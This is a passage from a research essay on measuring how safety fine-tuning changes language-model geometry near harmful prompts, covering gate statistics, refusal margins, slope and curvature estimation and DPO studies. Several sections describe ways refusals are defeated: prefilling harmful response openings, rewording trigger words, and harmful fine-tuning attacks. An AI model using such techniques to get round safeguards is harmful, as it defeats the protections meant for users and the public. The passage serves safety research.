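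The claim of exactness therefore holds for the cones, since gate signs sort inputs into them, but not for the affine maps. Statistics of the signs are still well defined, but they describe which gates are open and give little information about how much the output bends.

### Seven features and toxicity detection

Balestriero and colleagues compute seven such statistics in each layer. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, over the tokens, of the share of gates that are positive. The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of each token's distance to the nearest gate boundary, minₖ |wₖ·x| / ‖wₖ‖. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 features. Their published code uses only the gate projection, so it omits the up-projection and the x² term that comes from it.

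To test the features, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text. The non-toxic samples were 20,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, together with general-knowledge questions and clean Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset. The toxic samples were toxic Jigsaw comments and the Pile passages with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place. They scored each classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic sample above a random non-toxic one.

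| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best of six existing toxicity classifiers | 82.08% |
| Llama 2 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 99.18% |
| Mistral 7B, all layers, linear classifier | 98.45% |
| Llama 2 7B, first three layers, random forest | 94.68% |

The three-layer version took about 5 milliseconds per sample. On the official test for the Jigsaw comments alone, a stronger classifier using the features reached 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the leading competition entry. A linear classifier given a tenth of the training labels averaged 86.30% on held-out comments, so the features alone don't separate toxic comments that cleanly.

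The 99.18% probably overstates how well the features detect toxicity. With clean Jigsaw comments included in the non-toxic set, the linear classifier reached only 89.80% on Llama 2 and 88.14% on Mistral. According to the appendix with these results, other toxicity evaluations left those comments out, although the main text lists them. The features also identify a text's source very well. A linear classifier on Llama 2's features distinguished clean Jigsaw comments from text from six other sources with an AUC of 99.33%. If Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments appear only among the toxic samples, a classifier can do well by recognising their source. The rival detectors were separate, smaller models, so the comparison also doesn't show whether these features work better than a linear classifier on Llama's ordinary activations.

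The Mistral 7B result matters most for safety fine-tuning. Balestriero and colleagues included this model because it had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it did almost as well as Llama 2. Gate geometry therefore differs between toxic and clean text even without that training, so a difference between harmful and harmless prompts in one model is not evidence that safety training caused it.

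### Many gates switch when behaviour changes once

Gate statistics can also miss changes in behaviour. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) measured the boundary density between two activations by counting the neurons that are on for one and off for the other, then dividing by the distance between the activations. The density was slightly higher between images of different classes than between images of the same class in a trained image classifier, but not in an untrained network. But when they scaled activations up, the predicted class often changed in areas with few boundaries.

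Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, made a similar comparison in language models. They took two prompts that differed in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same phrase with "in" instead of "very". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a blend of the activations from the two prompts, moving from one to the other in 50 steps. With dissimilar endings, the output of Qwen2-0.5B stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again. With similar endings ("mist" and "dust"), it changed at a nearly even rate. Larger models and longer training gave sharper jumps.

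A blend between dissimilar prompts typically crossed one such jump, while hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign. A measurement of gate flips around a harmful prompt could therefore change a lot while refusal stayed the same. Measuring the refusal margin itself makes more sense, since it includes the effects of attention, normalisation and both halves of the gated layer.

### How linear a language model is around a prompt

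If the margin were close to linear around a prompt, curvature would add little information beyond the local slope. Several recent papers are relevant to this, though some of their titles overstate the results.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrites the computation of models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 as a single matrix multiplication of the input embeddings, with a relative error of about one in a million. The method freezes the softmax weights, the normalising lengths and the gate values at their values for the given prompt. This is like writing x² at x = 3 as 3·x, which gives the right value, 9, but has a slope of 3 instead of 6, and gives 12 instead of 16 at x = 4. Golden states that the match holds only at the prompt, not in its neighbourhood. The result helps interpret a single output, but it is not evidence that slopes stay constant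 around a prompt.

In *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well the gradient at one prompt predicts a model's output at nearby prompts. They gave models prompts with 50 worked examples of sentiment classification, took the gradient with respect to the embeddings, and used it to predict the output for other sets of examples. For prompts whose embeddings differed by 35% to 40%, the error was 1.40% for DeepSeek-7B and 0.30% for CodeLlama-34B.

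These figures are squared errors, so 1.40% corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the output. They are also relative to the size of the output rather than to how much it changed. If the output goes from 10 to 10.5 and the method predicts no change, the squared relative error is only 0.23%. The experiment shows that gradients can be good enough for choosing examples, but it doesn't show that the output is linear over such distances.

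*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) is a closer match to refusal. Its method changes a Llama model's internal activations to restore refusal and uses gradients to predict the effect of each change. Over 200 samples and seven layers, predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest tested, because more nonlinear computation lies between an early layer and the output. The input embeddings come even earlier, so a slope measured there should be trusted less.

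The response can also be flat close to the prompt and steep further out. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from "activation plateaus", where small changes to an activation have almost no effect downstream. The effect grew as a power of the size of the change, with an exponent above 2 in directions that seemed to correspond to features and about 2 in baseline directions. The paper leaves open whether this is error correction or some other learned robustness. Either way, a measurement at one distance in one type of direction can miss the pattern.

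### Choosing the output, the layer and the tokens

The choice of output probably matters most. A simple refusal margin is the score (logit) of a token that starts a refusal, such as "I", minus the score of one that starts compliance, such as "Sure". Because a model can refuse in many ways, a better version adds up the probabilities of several openings of each kind, then subtracts the logarithm of the compliance total from that of the refusal total.

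The top token's score is a poor substitute for the margin between refusing and complying, because it can change while the margin stays the same, and it has a kink wherever the top token changes. The probability of refusal is worse, because a confident model would look extremely smooth on this measure even if its margin were steep. If the model either refuses or complies, this probability is σ(m) for a margin m, and its slope is σ(m)·(1 − σ(m)) times the slope of the margin. At m = 8 that factor is about 1/3,000.

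A researcher also has to decide where in the response to measure the margin. The margin at the first response token shows whether the model starts to refuse. Measuring it again after a forced opening such as "Sure, here is" shows whether the model can still refuse after starting to comply, and the geometry there may be quite different.

The next choice is the layer at which to move the input. Moving the embeddings fits the definition of input curvature and covers everything the model computes, including whatever safety training changed in the early layers. Moving activations at a middle layer gives more nearly linear responses but leaves out the earlier layers. Distances also aren't comparable between layers. The spike tokens found by Sun and colleagues make comparison harder at middle layers, because a step set as a fraction of the average activation length would mostly reflect a few enormous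 vectors. It seems best to use the embeddings for the main result and one or two middle layers as a check.

The natural choice is to move the tokens of the user's request and leave the chat format's fixed markers alone, since a user can't edit the markers. Janiak and colleagues moved only the last token, which takes less compute and gives cleaner curves but misses changes spread over the request.

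### Choosing directions and distances

Random directions are the easiest to generate, but measurements along them are the hardest to interpret. In the 81,920-dimensional space of a 20-token prompt in Llama 3 8B, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, and the slope along it is typically 1/286 of the full local slope. Averaging curvature over random directions can also hide a sharply curved direction. The average is the sum of the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix H, divided by 81,920, so one direction with a curvature of 100, among others with none, would give an average of about 0.001. Positive and negative curvatures also cancel in the sum.

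Moving a prompt's embeddings in a random direction also takes them away from the embeddings of real text. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) finds that real activations sit in distinct basins that pull in nearby points, which distinguishes them from synthetic activations with similar statistics. Something similar may hold for embeddings. If so, measurements along random directions would show how the model handles inputs that no user can type. Random directions are still a useful baseline for the other directions.

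A direction from a prompt to its paraphrase follows a change that a user could make. But rewording often changes how the text splits into tokens, so the fifth token of one version no longer corresponds to the fifth of the other. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) raises this problem for typos and synonyms in its comparisons. The simplest remedy is to use only paraphrases that replace one token with one other token.

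The directions most relevant to refusal run from a harmful prompt to a similar harmless one, such as from "How do I steal a car" to "How do I start a car". They cross the boundary between refusing and complying, so measurements along them show how sharply the model separates the two requests. The gradient direction is also worth measuring along, because the previous section's distance estimate, margin divided by slope, assumes that the margin falls linearly in that direction.

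Distances need a unit that is meaningful for text. One option is the median distance, over the prompt's tokens, from a token's embedding to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary. The steps could then be 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 times that median. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) used steps of 0.2 times the distance between one token's activation and the next. (Its "contextual curvature" is how sharply the path of activations turns from token to token, which is different from input curvature.) The researcher should also specify whether a distance refers to each token or to the whole prompt. If all 20 tokens of a prompt move by the same amount, the whole prompt moves √20, or about 4.5, times as far as each token.

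### Estimating slope and curvature

Measuring the local slope takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The researcher computes the margin and its gradient with respect to the embeddings, then takes that gradient's norm over the tokens in question. According to Zhang and colleagues, this takes the equivalent of about three forward passes in total and less than 30% more memory than ordinary use.

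When only forward passes are possible, the slope can be estimated by adding noise instead of computing the gradient. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random noise to all the token embeddings and measures how much a token's probability varies. If the same method is applied to the margin, using noise with a small standard deviation s, the margin's variance is approximately s² times the squared slope. Estimating this variance accurately takes many passes.

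There are three practical ways to estimate curvature:

- A Hessian-vector product gives H·v for a chosen direction v without ever writing out H, which would have 6.7 billion entries for the 20-token prompt. The researcher computes the gradient, takes its dot product with v, and differentiates again. The cost is a few times that of a gradient, and many fast attention routines don't support the second differentiation, so a slower one may be necessary.
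- The difference between the gradients at x + hv and x − hv, divided by 2h, approximates H·v over a finite step. It costs about six forward passes and works with the fast routines.
- The three-point formula from the previous section needs only values of the margin. With 30 directions and five distances, it takes 301 forward passes per prompt, since all the directions share the central point.

The Hessian-vector product H·v is exact at the prompt but can miss a sharp bend nearby, so the main result should come from finite steps. H·v can also be used to measure overall curvature. The average of ‖H·v‖² over random directions is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by the dimension, and squaring keeps positive and negative curvatures from canceling. To find the sharpest curvature, the researcher can apply H to a random vector, rescale the result to length 1, and repeat perhaps 20 times.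 The vector usually settles on the direction whose curvature is largest in absolute value.

### Signs of a bad estimate

Rounding is the most common problem. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 8 and 16 in steps of 1/16. If one score in the three-point formula is rounded one step too high and h is 0.1, the formula gives a spurious curvature of 6.25. An estimate that roughly quadruples each time h halves is a sign of this error. Running the model in 32-bit precision mostly fixes it. Golden's reconstruction error, for example, was about a thousand times smaller in 32-bit than in 16-bit.

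A second check is to compare predicted changes in the margin with actual ones. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) offers a good example, though it takes steps in the weights rather than the input. In its test on Qwen3-4B, a line fitted to the predicted and actual changes had a slope near 1 for step sizes up to 0.01, but the predictions no longer matched at 0.1. The slope matters as well as the correlation, because predictions that were all half the true size would still correlate perfectly. If the predictions fail even at the smallest distance, either the gradient is wrong or the margin bends very close to the prompt. A Hessian-vector product can help tell which.

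The margin can also stop measuring refusal. Far enough from real text, a model may put little probability on either refusal or compliance openings and produce something incoherent, while the margin between them still looks normal. It helps to record the total probability of these openings at every point and to discard distances at which it drops sharply. If a result depends on one or two of the random directions, or changes sign with a fresh set, there are too few directions.

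## Comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning

The closest direct evidence that safety fine-tuning changes the geometry around prompts comes from one experiment by Jain and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024). They measured local slope rather than region density, in a model of about three million parameters that they had trained on an artificial language.

### A language with forbidden combinations

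Whether a request is harmful often depends on the combination of a task and a subject. Designing a bomb is harmful, for example, but designing a bicycle or writing a history of bombs is not. To reproduce this in a simple setting, Jain and colleagues built prompts from two task symbols followed by 15 to 25 text symbols. Each task symbol stands for a substitution cipher, which swaps every text symbol for another. The model has to apply both ciphers in turn and output the result. The text is generated by one of four grammars, and the same task symbol can stand for different ciphers in different grammars, so the model has to infer the grammar from the context.

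For safety training, they used one grammar and split it into two branches to represent subjects. Eight task symbols are safe and two are unsafe in one branch, and these numbers are reversed in the other. A prompt is unsafe if both of its task symbols are unsafe for its branch. The correct response to a safe prompt is still the enciphered text, while the correct response to an unsafe one is a "null" symbol repeated to the end, which represents the stock refusals of real chatbots.

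After 100,000 steps of pretraining and instruction training, Jain and colleagues gave the six-layer model 10,000 steps of safety training by one of three methods: supervised training, DPO, or unlearning, which makes the refusal more likely and the compliant answer less likely. They ran each method at two learning rates, producing six models. All six scored at least 98.6% on following safe instructions and at least 99.6% on printing the null symbol for unsafe ones.

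### Slopes fell for unsafe prompts and rose for safe ones

The paper measures the local slope of the score for the model's most likely next symbol at the end of each prompt, before and after safety training. The slopes fell for unsafe prompts and rose for safe ones. The fall was larger under DPO and unlearning than under supervised training. The paper shows this in histograms and gives no averages, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

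They also moved the weights in small steps from the old model to the new one, and then up to 50% further in the same direction. The histograms for safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart as the weights changed. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of where training stopped.

All six models refused almost perfectly, so counting refusals on ordinary unsafe prompts would hardly have distinguished them, but their slopes differed by method. This suggests that geometry may contain information that refusal rates lack, though a three-million-parameter cipher model is very different from a chatbot.

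No one seems to have published this experiment on a large language model. Jain and colleagues say in their abstract that they validated their findings "wherever possible" on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but in their conference slides they say only that they verified "(some)" of the claims. Their Llama checks cover clusters of activations, changes in the weights and the directions that activations occupy. In the August 2024 version of the paper, every slope plot, including those in the appendix, comes from the cipher model.

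A slope comparison on Llama 2 would have been hard to interpret anyway. As Jain and colleagues point out, Meta released the pretrained model and the chat model but no version with instruction training alone. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from instruction training rather than safety training.

### A flat region may record a stock refusal

Jain and colleagues attribute the fall in slope to how little refusals vary. Before safety training, the correct first symbol of the response to an unsafe prompt depends on the first symbol of the text, the two ciphers and the grammar. After safety training, the correct first symbol is the null symbol whatever the text contains, so the model's score for that symbol doesn't have to depend on most of the input.

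This is probably correct, and it weakens the case for slope as a measure of depth. A model could learn to print "I can't help with that" whenever it detects the word "bomb". Once that detector is fully on, small changes anywhere in the prompt would hardly affect the refusal score, so the area around the prompt would look very flat. A user could still get past the refusal by writing "explosive device". The flatness would come from the stock reply and would not measure how many phrasings of the request the model recognises.

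The choice of output adds a second difficulty. Jain and colleagues measured the slope of the top score, and safety training changes which score is on top. Suppose that, along some direction t in the input, a model's scores for complying and refusing are

comply = 10 + 4t  refuse = 8 + 0.5t

At t = 0 the model complies, and the slope of the top score is 4. Suppose fine-tuning only adds 5 to the refusal score. The refusal score at t = 0 is then 13, so the model refuses, and the slope of the top score is 0.5. The refusal margin has a slope of −3.5 both before and after fine-tuning, but a researcher measuring the top score's slope would report an eightfold fall in sensitivity. The model stops refusing at t = 0.86, which cannot be predicted from the top score's slope at the prompt.

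It is unknown how much of the measured fall came from this switch. In the cipher model, the top-scoring symbol was an enciphered symbol before safety training and the null symbol afterwards, so the switch happened on nearly every unsafe prompt.

The explanation also doesn't account for the rise for safe prompts. The model may have had to become more sensitive in order to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones that share most of their symbols. The rise could also come from extra training. Safety training included safe prompts with their usual answers, so the model trained on them for 10,000 more steps. Extra training tends to make a model more confident, and multiplying all of its scores by 1.2 would raise every slope by 20%.

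To test whether the stock reply causes the slopes around unsafe prompts to fall, someone could keep the same grammar but train the model to answer those prompts with a different cipher instead of the null symbol. The model would still have to treat unsafe prompts as a separate class, but its answers to them would vary as much as before. If the slopes no longer fell, the stock reply was responsible. The test would take little compute, since pretraining and instruction training together took Jain and colleagues a little over eight hours on a single graphics card.

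### How many neurons should switch by chance

No published study appears to have counted the linear regions, or the gates that switch, near a prompt before and after safety training. Such a comparison would need a baseline for uninteresting changes in these counts, because any change to the weights will move some region boundaries.

Suppose the input z to one gate in a feed-forward layer follows a bell curve centred on zero across many prompts. Suppose also that fine-tuning adds a change to z that is independent of z and has a spread r times as large. The gate switches state if the change flips the sign of z.

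The probability follows from a picture. Plot z along one axis and the change, divided by r, along the other, and the points form a round cloud. The old boundary is one straight line through its centre and the new boundary is another, tilted from the first by an angle of arctan(r). The points that switch lie in the two thin wedges between the lines. Together these take up 2·arctan(r) out of a full turn of 2π, so

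share of gates that switch = arctan(r) / π

A feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 gates, which gives the following expectations for a single token:

| Size of change (r) | Share that switches | Gates out of 11,008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.32% | 35 |
| 5% | 1.59% | 175 |
| 10% | 3.17% | 349 |

A 1% change in every layer would switch the state of about 1,120 of the model's 352,256 gates on each token. So if a study reported that "over a thousand neurons changed state around harmful prompts", a small, untargeted change could produce the same result.

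Real gates are not all centred on zero, and a gate whose input is usually well below zero switches less often because few prompts bring it near its boundary. When the average is m spreads away from zero, the share for small r is roughly (r/π)·e^(−m²/2). At r = 1%, a layer would have 21 switches if every gate's average were one spread below zero, and about 5 if every average were two spreads below. A researcher can record each gate's average and spread on reference prompts, estimate r from the two models, and add up the expected switches across gates.

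Rounding can also affect the comparison, because storing a number in bfloat16 can alter it by up to about 0.4%, which is close to a 1% change. Both models should run in 32-bit precision. Running the same model twice with different batch sizes would also show how many gates switch when the weights have not changed.

### Why density hardly moves

If every kink on a line moves 0.1 to the right, the number of kinks per unit of distance stays the same, but the activation pattern changes at every point a kink passed over. Small independent changes in a large network have much the same effect.

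In the Llama layer, again assuming that the gates are centred, about 877 of the 11,008 gates have inputs within a tenth of a spread of zero, so they are a reasonable stand-in for the boundaries near a prompt. After an independent 1% change, about 35 of them leave this band and about 35 others enter it, and the expected net change is 0.04 of a gate. The net change is so small because, for a change of size r, the number of switches grows in proportion to r, while the expected change in density grows in proportion to r².

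If the gates move independently, the numbers of entries and exits on any one prompt typically differ by about 8, or 1% of the band, and this noise would hide a small real change in density. Comparing patterns avoids this problem because an unchanged model would show no switches apart from those caused by rounding. Displaced patterns are therefore a more sensitive sign than a change in density that fine-tuning has changed the model near a prompt.

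Density is less sensitive than the number of switched gates, but harder to change by accident. It moves noticeably when training pushes many gates the same way relative to their boundaries. For example, if gates whose averages are two spreads below zero all shift towards zero by 1% of a spread, the number near their boundaries rises by about 2%. Independent 1% changes to the same gates would be expected to raise it by only about 0.015%. A steady change in density over many prompts would therefore be evidence of coordinated movement, whereas a few dozen switched gates per layer would not. I expect a good study to report both density and the number of switched gates.

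### Displaced patterns after preference training

Two studies of DPO come close to testing this, though both trained models to avoid toxic language rather than to refuse requests. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The model's toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had already found neurons whose outputs push the model towards toxic words, and they expected training to have changed those neurons.

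Fine-tuning had barely changed these neurons. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations reaching the neurons, so that they now tended to fall outside the regions where the neurons switch on. Lee and colleagues describe this as a learned offset that bypasses the toxic regions. In the terms used here, the prompts moved across boundaries that stayed roughly in place.

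Many neurons can switch even when the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees. For inputs that point in random directions, the share of neurons that switch is that angle divided by 180 degrees, or 4.5%. That is about 185 of the 4,096 neurons in a GPT-2 Medium layer. This is a ceiling, and the true share may be far lower. Lee and colleagues tracked the average activation of selected neurons and did not count switches across whole layers.

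Selecting neurons in advance misses most of DPO's effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each of four models before DPO and set their activations to their values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, and only 2% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts spread over all the feed-forward neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons moved the output away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so most of the movement cancelled out.

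This roughly matches the case where patterns change but density doesn't. However, Yang and colleagues sorted the shifts by their effect on toxicity, not by whether they moved neurons closer to their boundaries.

Their figures also give some idea of realistic sizes for r. The typical shift in a neuron's activation was 0.66% in Llama 3.1 8B and 16.71% in Mistral 7B. With these values for r, the formula gives about 30 and 755 switches in a layer of 14,336 gates. The conversion is rough because the percentages describe averaged activations after the nonlinearity, whereas r refers to the gate's input before it.

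The shifts differ 25-fold between two models of similar size, but the changes in their behaviour were much closer. DPO cut Llama's toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241 and Mistral's from 0.507 to 0.191. The number of switched gates is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, and a threshold that works for one model family can't be used for another.

### Refusing without moving a boundary

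Behaviour can even change completely without any hidden boundary moving. The output layer, the last step in a language model, has no gates. It scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden vector h and that token's weights u.

Suppose some direction v in the hidden space has v·h = 1 for harmful requests and v·h = 0 for harmless ones. Such a direction could easily exist before any safety training, since the gate features of Balestriero and colleagues separated toxic from clean text in a Mistral model without preference training. Adding 5v to the weights of the token "I", which opens a refusal, raises the score of "I" by 5 for harmful requests and leaves all other scores, and every score for harmless requests, unchanged. If "Sure" was ahead by 2 on a harmful request, "I" is now ahead by 3, and the model starts to refuse.

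No hidden neuron has received a different input on either kind of prompt. Region counts, local complexity and activation patterns would all show a change of exactly zero, at every prompt and every distance, in a model that has gone from complying to refusing. (This assumes separate weights for the output layer and the embeddings, as in Llama 2. Some models share them, and there the change would move the prompts as well.)

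Such a model would have learned little more than a new first word, which is about as shallow as safety training can be. So a zero reading together with a large change in refusals would be good evidence of shallow training. On its own, a zero reading could also mean that there was no training. A large reading wouldn't show that the safety training was deep, because any kind of training could produce one.

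The size of the weight change does not help here either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) bounds how much a model's rate of unsafe answers can change when its weights stay close to their starting point. The bound depends on the rate's sensitivity to the weights, which the paper does not estimate and says may be large. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, its output changes abruptly when one token's score overtakes another's. For example, if "Sure" leads "I" by 0.01, a change of only 0.02 in the difference between their scores puts "I" ahead by 0.01.

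### When fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights

The output-layer example is exactly linear, in that doubling the change to the weights doubles the change in the scores. Whole-model fine-tuning can be approximately linear too. In that case each output is close to its old value plus the gradient with respect to the weights, multiplied by the change in the weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

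This is linearity in the weights θ, for a fixed prompt x. The model can still be as curved as ever in x.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, study when the approximation holds. They add a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With this penalty, they prove that the distance the weights travel in training time t is at most

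2 · Lip(f) · (initial error) · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

where Lip(f) limits how steeply the output responds to the weights. Without the penalty, the last factor is simply t. For λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the penalty reduces it from 100 to about 10. They go on to bound the gap between the real fine-tuned model and its linear approximation.

It is unclear how far these results apply to safety training. The proofs assume a squared-error loss, and language models usually train on a different one. The bound on the gap grows with training time, and a very strong penalty can stop the model from learning its task. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also acknowledge earlier results in which fine-tuning without the penalty was not always close to linear. It seems safest to check for near-linearity in each model.

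Even where the linear approximation holds, fine-tuning can move activation boundaries. Suppose it raises the threshold of the neuron 2·max(0, x − 1) from 1 to 1.01. The kink moves to x = 1.01, while the linear approximation keeps it at x = 1 and lowers the output by 0.02 everywhere above that point. The two agree exactly except between 1 and 1.01, where they differ by at most 0.02. Any prompt in that gap has a new activation pattern, but the switch has almost no effect on the output.

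In a nearly linear fine-tune, most of the change in behaviour comes from neurons that stay in the same state and pass on slightly different values. Counting boundaries would miss this change, but the slope of the refusal margin could still change a lot, since many small contributions can add up along one direction.

A researcher can check for near-linearity by mixing the weights of the two models, as Jain and colleagues did for their slopes. Suppose the refusal margin on a prompt is −2 in the original model and 3 in the safety-trained one. If fine-tuning is close to linear, a model with weights halfway between the two should have a margin near 0.5. A margin of −1.9 would mean that nearly all of the change happened in the second half, because of switching or some other nonlinear effect. Three points could line up by chance, so it makes sense to use about ten mixtures and a few hundred prompts,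 with one forward pass for each mixture on each prompt.

### Which models to compare

The choice of models to compare matters as much as the measurement. Llama 2 and its chat version differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of safety fine-tuning. The pretrained model also wasn't trained on the chat format, so the markers around the prompt would account for part of any difference.

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two cleaner pairs of open models, in which both models have the same architecture and the "before" model already follows instructions. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which had further safety training on about 15,000 examples, roughly 10,000 direct harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts. The second is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a version fine-tuned on a safety dataset. These pairs would be the natural choice for repeating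 the slope experiment.

Even a clean pair shows only that safety training changed something. To find out what was responsible, a researcher has to train further copies of the "before" model:

| Further training | What a similar geometric change would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions with ordinary answers | Any further training has this effect |
| Refusals of harmless questions, such as those about cookery | The effect comes from refusing, whatever the topic |
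| One fixed, friendly reply to all cookery questions | The effect comes from giving a stock reply |
| Refusals of harmful requests, each worded differently | The effect doesn't depend on stock wording |

I think the cookery models are the most useful and the easiest to leave out. If the area around cookery questions becomes as flat in them as the area around harmful requests does in the safety-trained model, the flattening has nothing to do with safety. The measurement should cover harmful, cookery and unrelated prompts for each model, because a change that appears equally around all three isn't specific to what the model learned to refuse.

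The copies should have training of equal size, but equal numbers of steps can move the weights by very different amounts. One solution is to stop each run when the weights have moved as far as they did in safety training, and to report the number of steps as well. Adding random noise of the same size is not a substitute, because it badly damaged the model in Altaf's experiment.

The safety fine-tuning and the fine-tuning it is compared with must also use the same training method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on responses the model generated during training made its internal connections more active on average and spread the activity more evenly. DPO also spread the activity more evenly, but did not consistently raise it above the level after supervised training. Comparing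 DPO on safety data with supervised training on cookery data would therefore not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the topic.

Jain and colleagues included this kind of control when they analyzed the weights, training a baseline model on instructions without any null responses. They describe no such baseline for the slopes, which is the biggest gap in the experiment. Without one, the rise in slope around safe prompts, in particular, could be an effect of further training in general.

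The harmless training should also start from the "before" model, not the safety-trained one, because harmless fine-tuning can itself weaken refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that refuse less after such training, even though a linear classifier can still identify harmful requests from their activations. A geometric measure that mainly tracked the difference between harmful and harmless text could therefore fail to detect that a model had stopped refusing.

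## Checking depth by tokens, directions and coverage

A geometric change after safety training is evidence about depth only if someone has also measured depth in another way. Researchers have measured it for all three meanings of "shallow", but almost never alongside a geometric measurement. Their results also affect how to measure the geometry, because a model can be shallow in ways that a measurement at the end of the prompt would miss.

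### Divergence at each response token

Qi and colleagues, who define depth by position in the response, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their chat versions. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. At each position k, they gave both models the request x and the harmful answer y up to that point, and compared the models' predictions for the next token using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

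KLₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · log[ P_chat(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / P_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero if the two predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of the response. The chat model gives "I" a probability of 95% and "Sure" 5%, while the base model gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.95·ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0.8), or 1.34. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the chat model might split 60–40 between two ways of continuing the instructions and the base model 70–30, so the divergence is only 0.02.

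The real models also diverged much more over the first few tokens than later. Some of this may have nothing to do with safety, since a chat model also learns how to open an ordinary reply. But two other experiments by Qi and colleagues are more directly about safety. In one, the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its response had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore score well on this benchmark by learning little more than a new opening.

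The other experiment forced the chat model past its usual opening. Left to start its own responses, it gave almost no harmful answers. When the response already contained the start of a harmful answer, it often continued:

| Harmful tokens already in the response | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
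| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The last column shows a version that Qi and colleagues trained further on 256 "safety recovery" examples, mixed with ordinary instructions. The refusal came straight after the request in half of the draws, and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, often in mid-sentence, in the other half. The extra training increased the divergence from the base model at later positions and reduced general helpfulness only slightly. The two versions share most of their training but differ greatly in token depth, so they are a good pair for testing a geometric measure.

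Restricting changes to the first few tokens of an answer also made the model more resistant to harmful further training. Qi and colleagues repeated the 100-example attack from the first section, adding a penalty that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their old values and constrained later tokens only loosely. The rate of harmful answers rose to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

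### Why training concentrates on the opening

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the pattern to a property of the base model called autoregressive consistency. Once a response is under way, the base model can predict how it will continue. Formally, for any small ε there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε.

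In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.05 at the start of a refusal, the push is 0.95. After "I cannot fulfill your", it might give "request" a probability of 0.98, for a push of only 0.02. Lyu and colleagues prove that under both supervised training and DPO, such late positions contribute little to the gradient and their predictions stay close to the base model's. The proof also limits how far the weights may move.

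Their measurements support a weaker version of this property. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the average probability of the next token in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, as Lyu and colleagues say, but far from certainty. The push on a token with probability 0.5 is still 0.5, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. Their bound on the gradient is proportional to √(2ε), and at ε = 0.5 it rules nothing out. The theorem therefore shows how shallow training could arise, but real refusals may not be predictable enough for it to apply.

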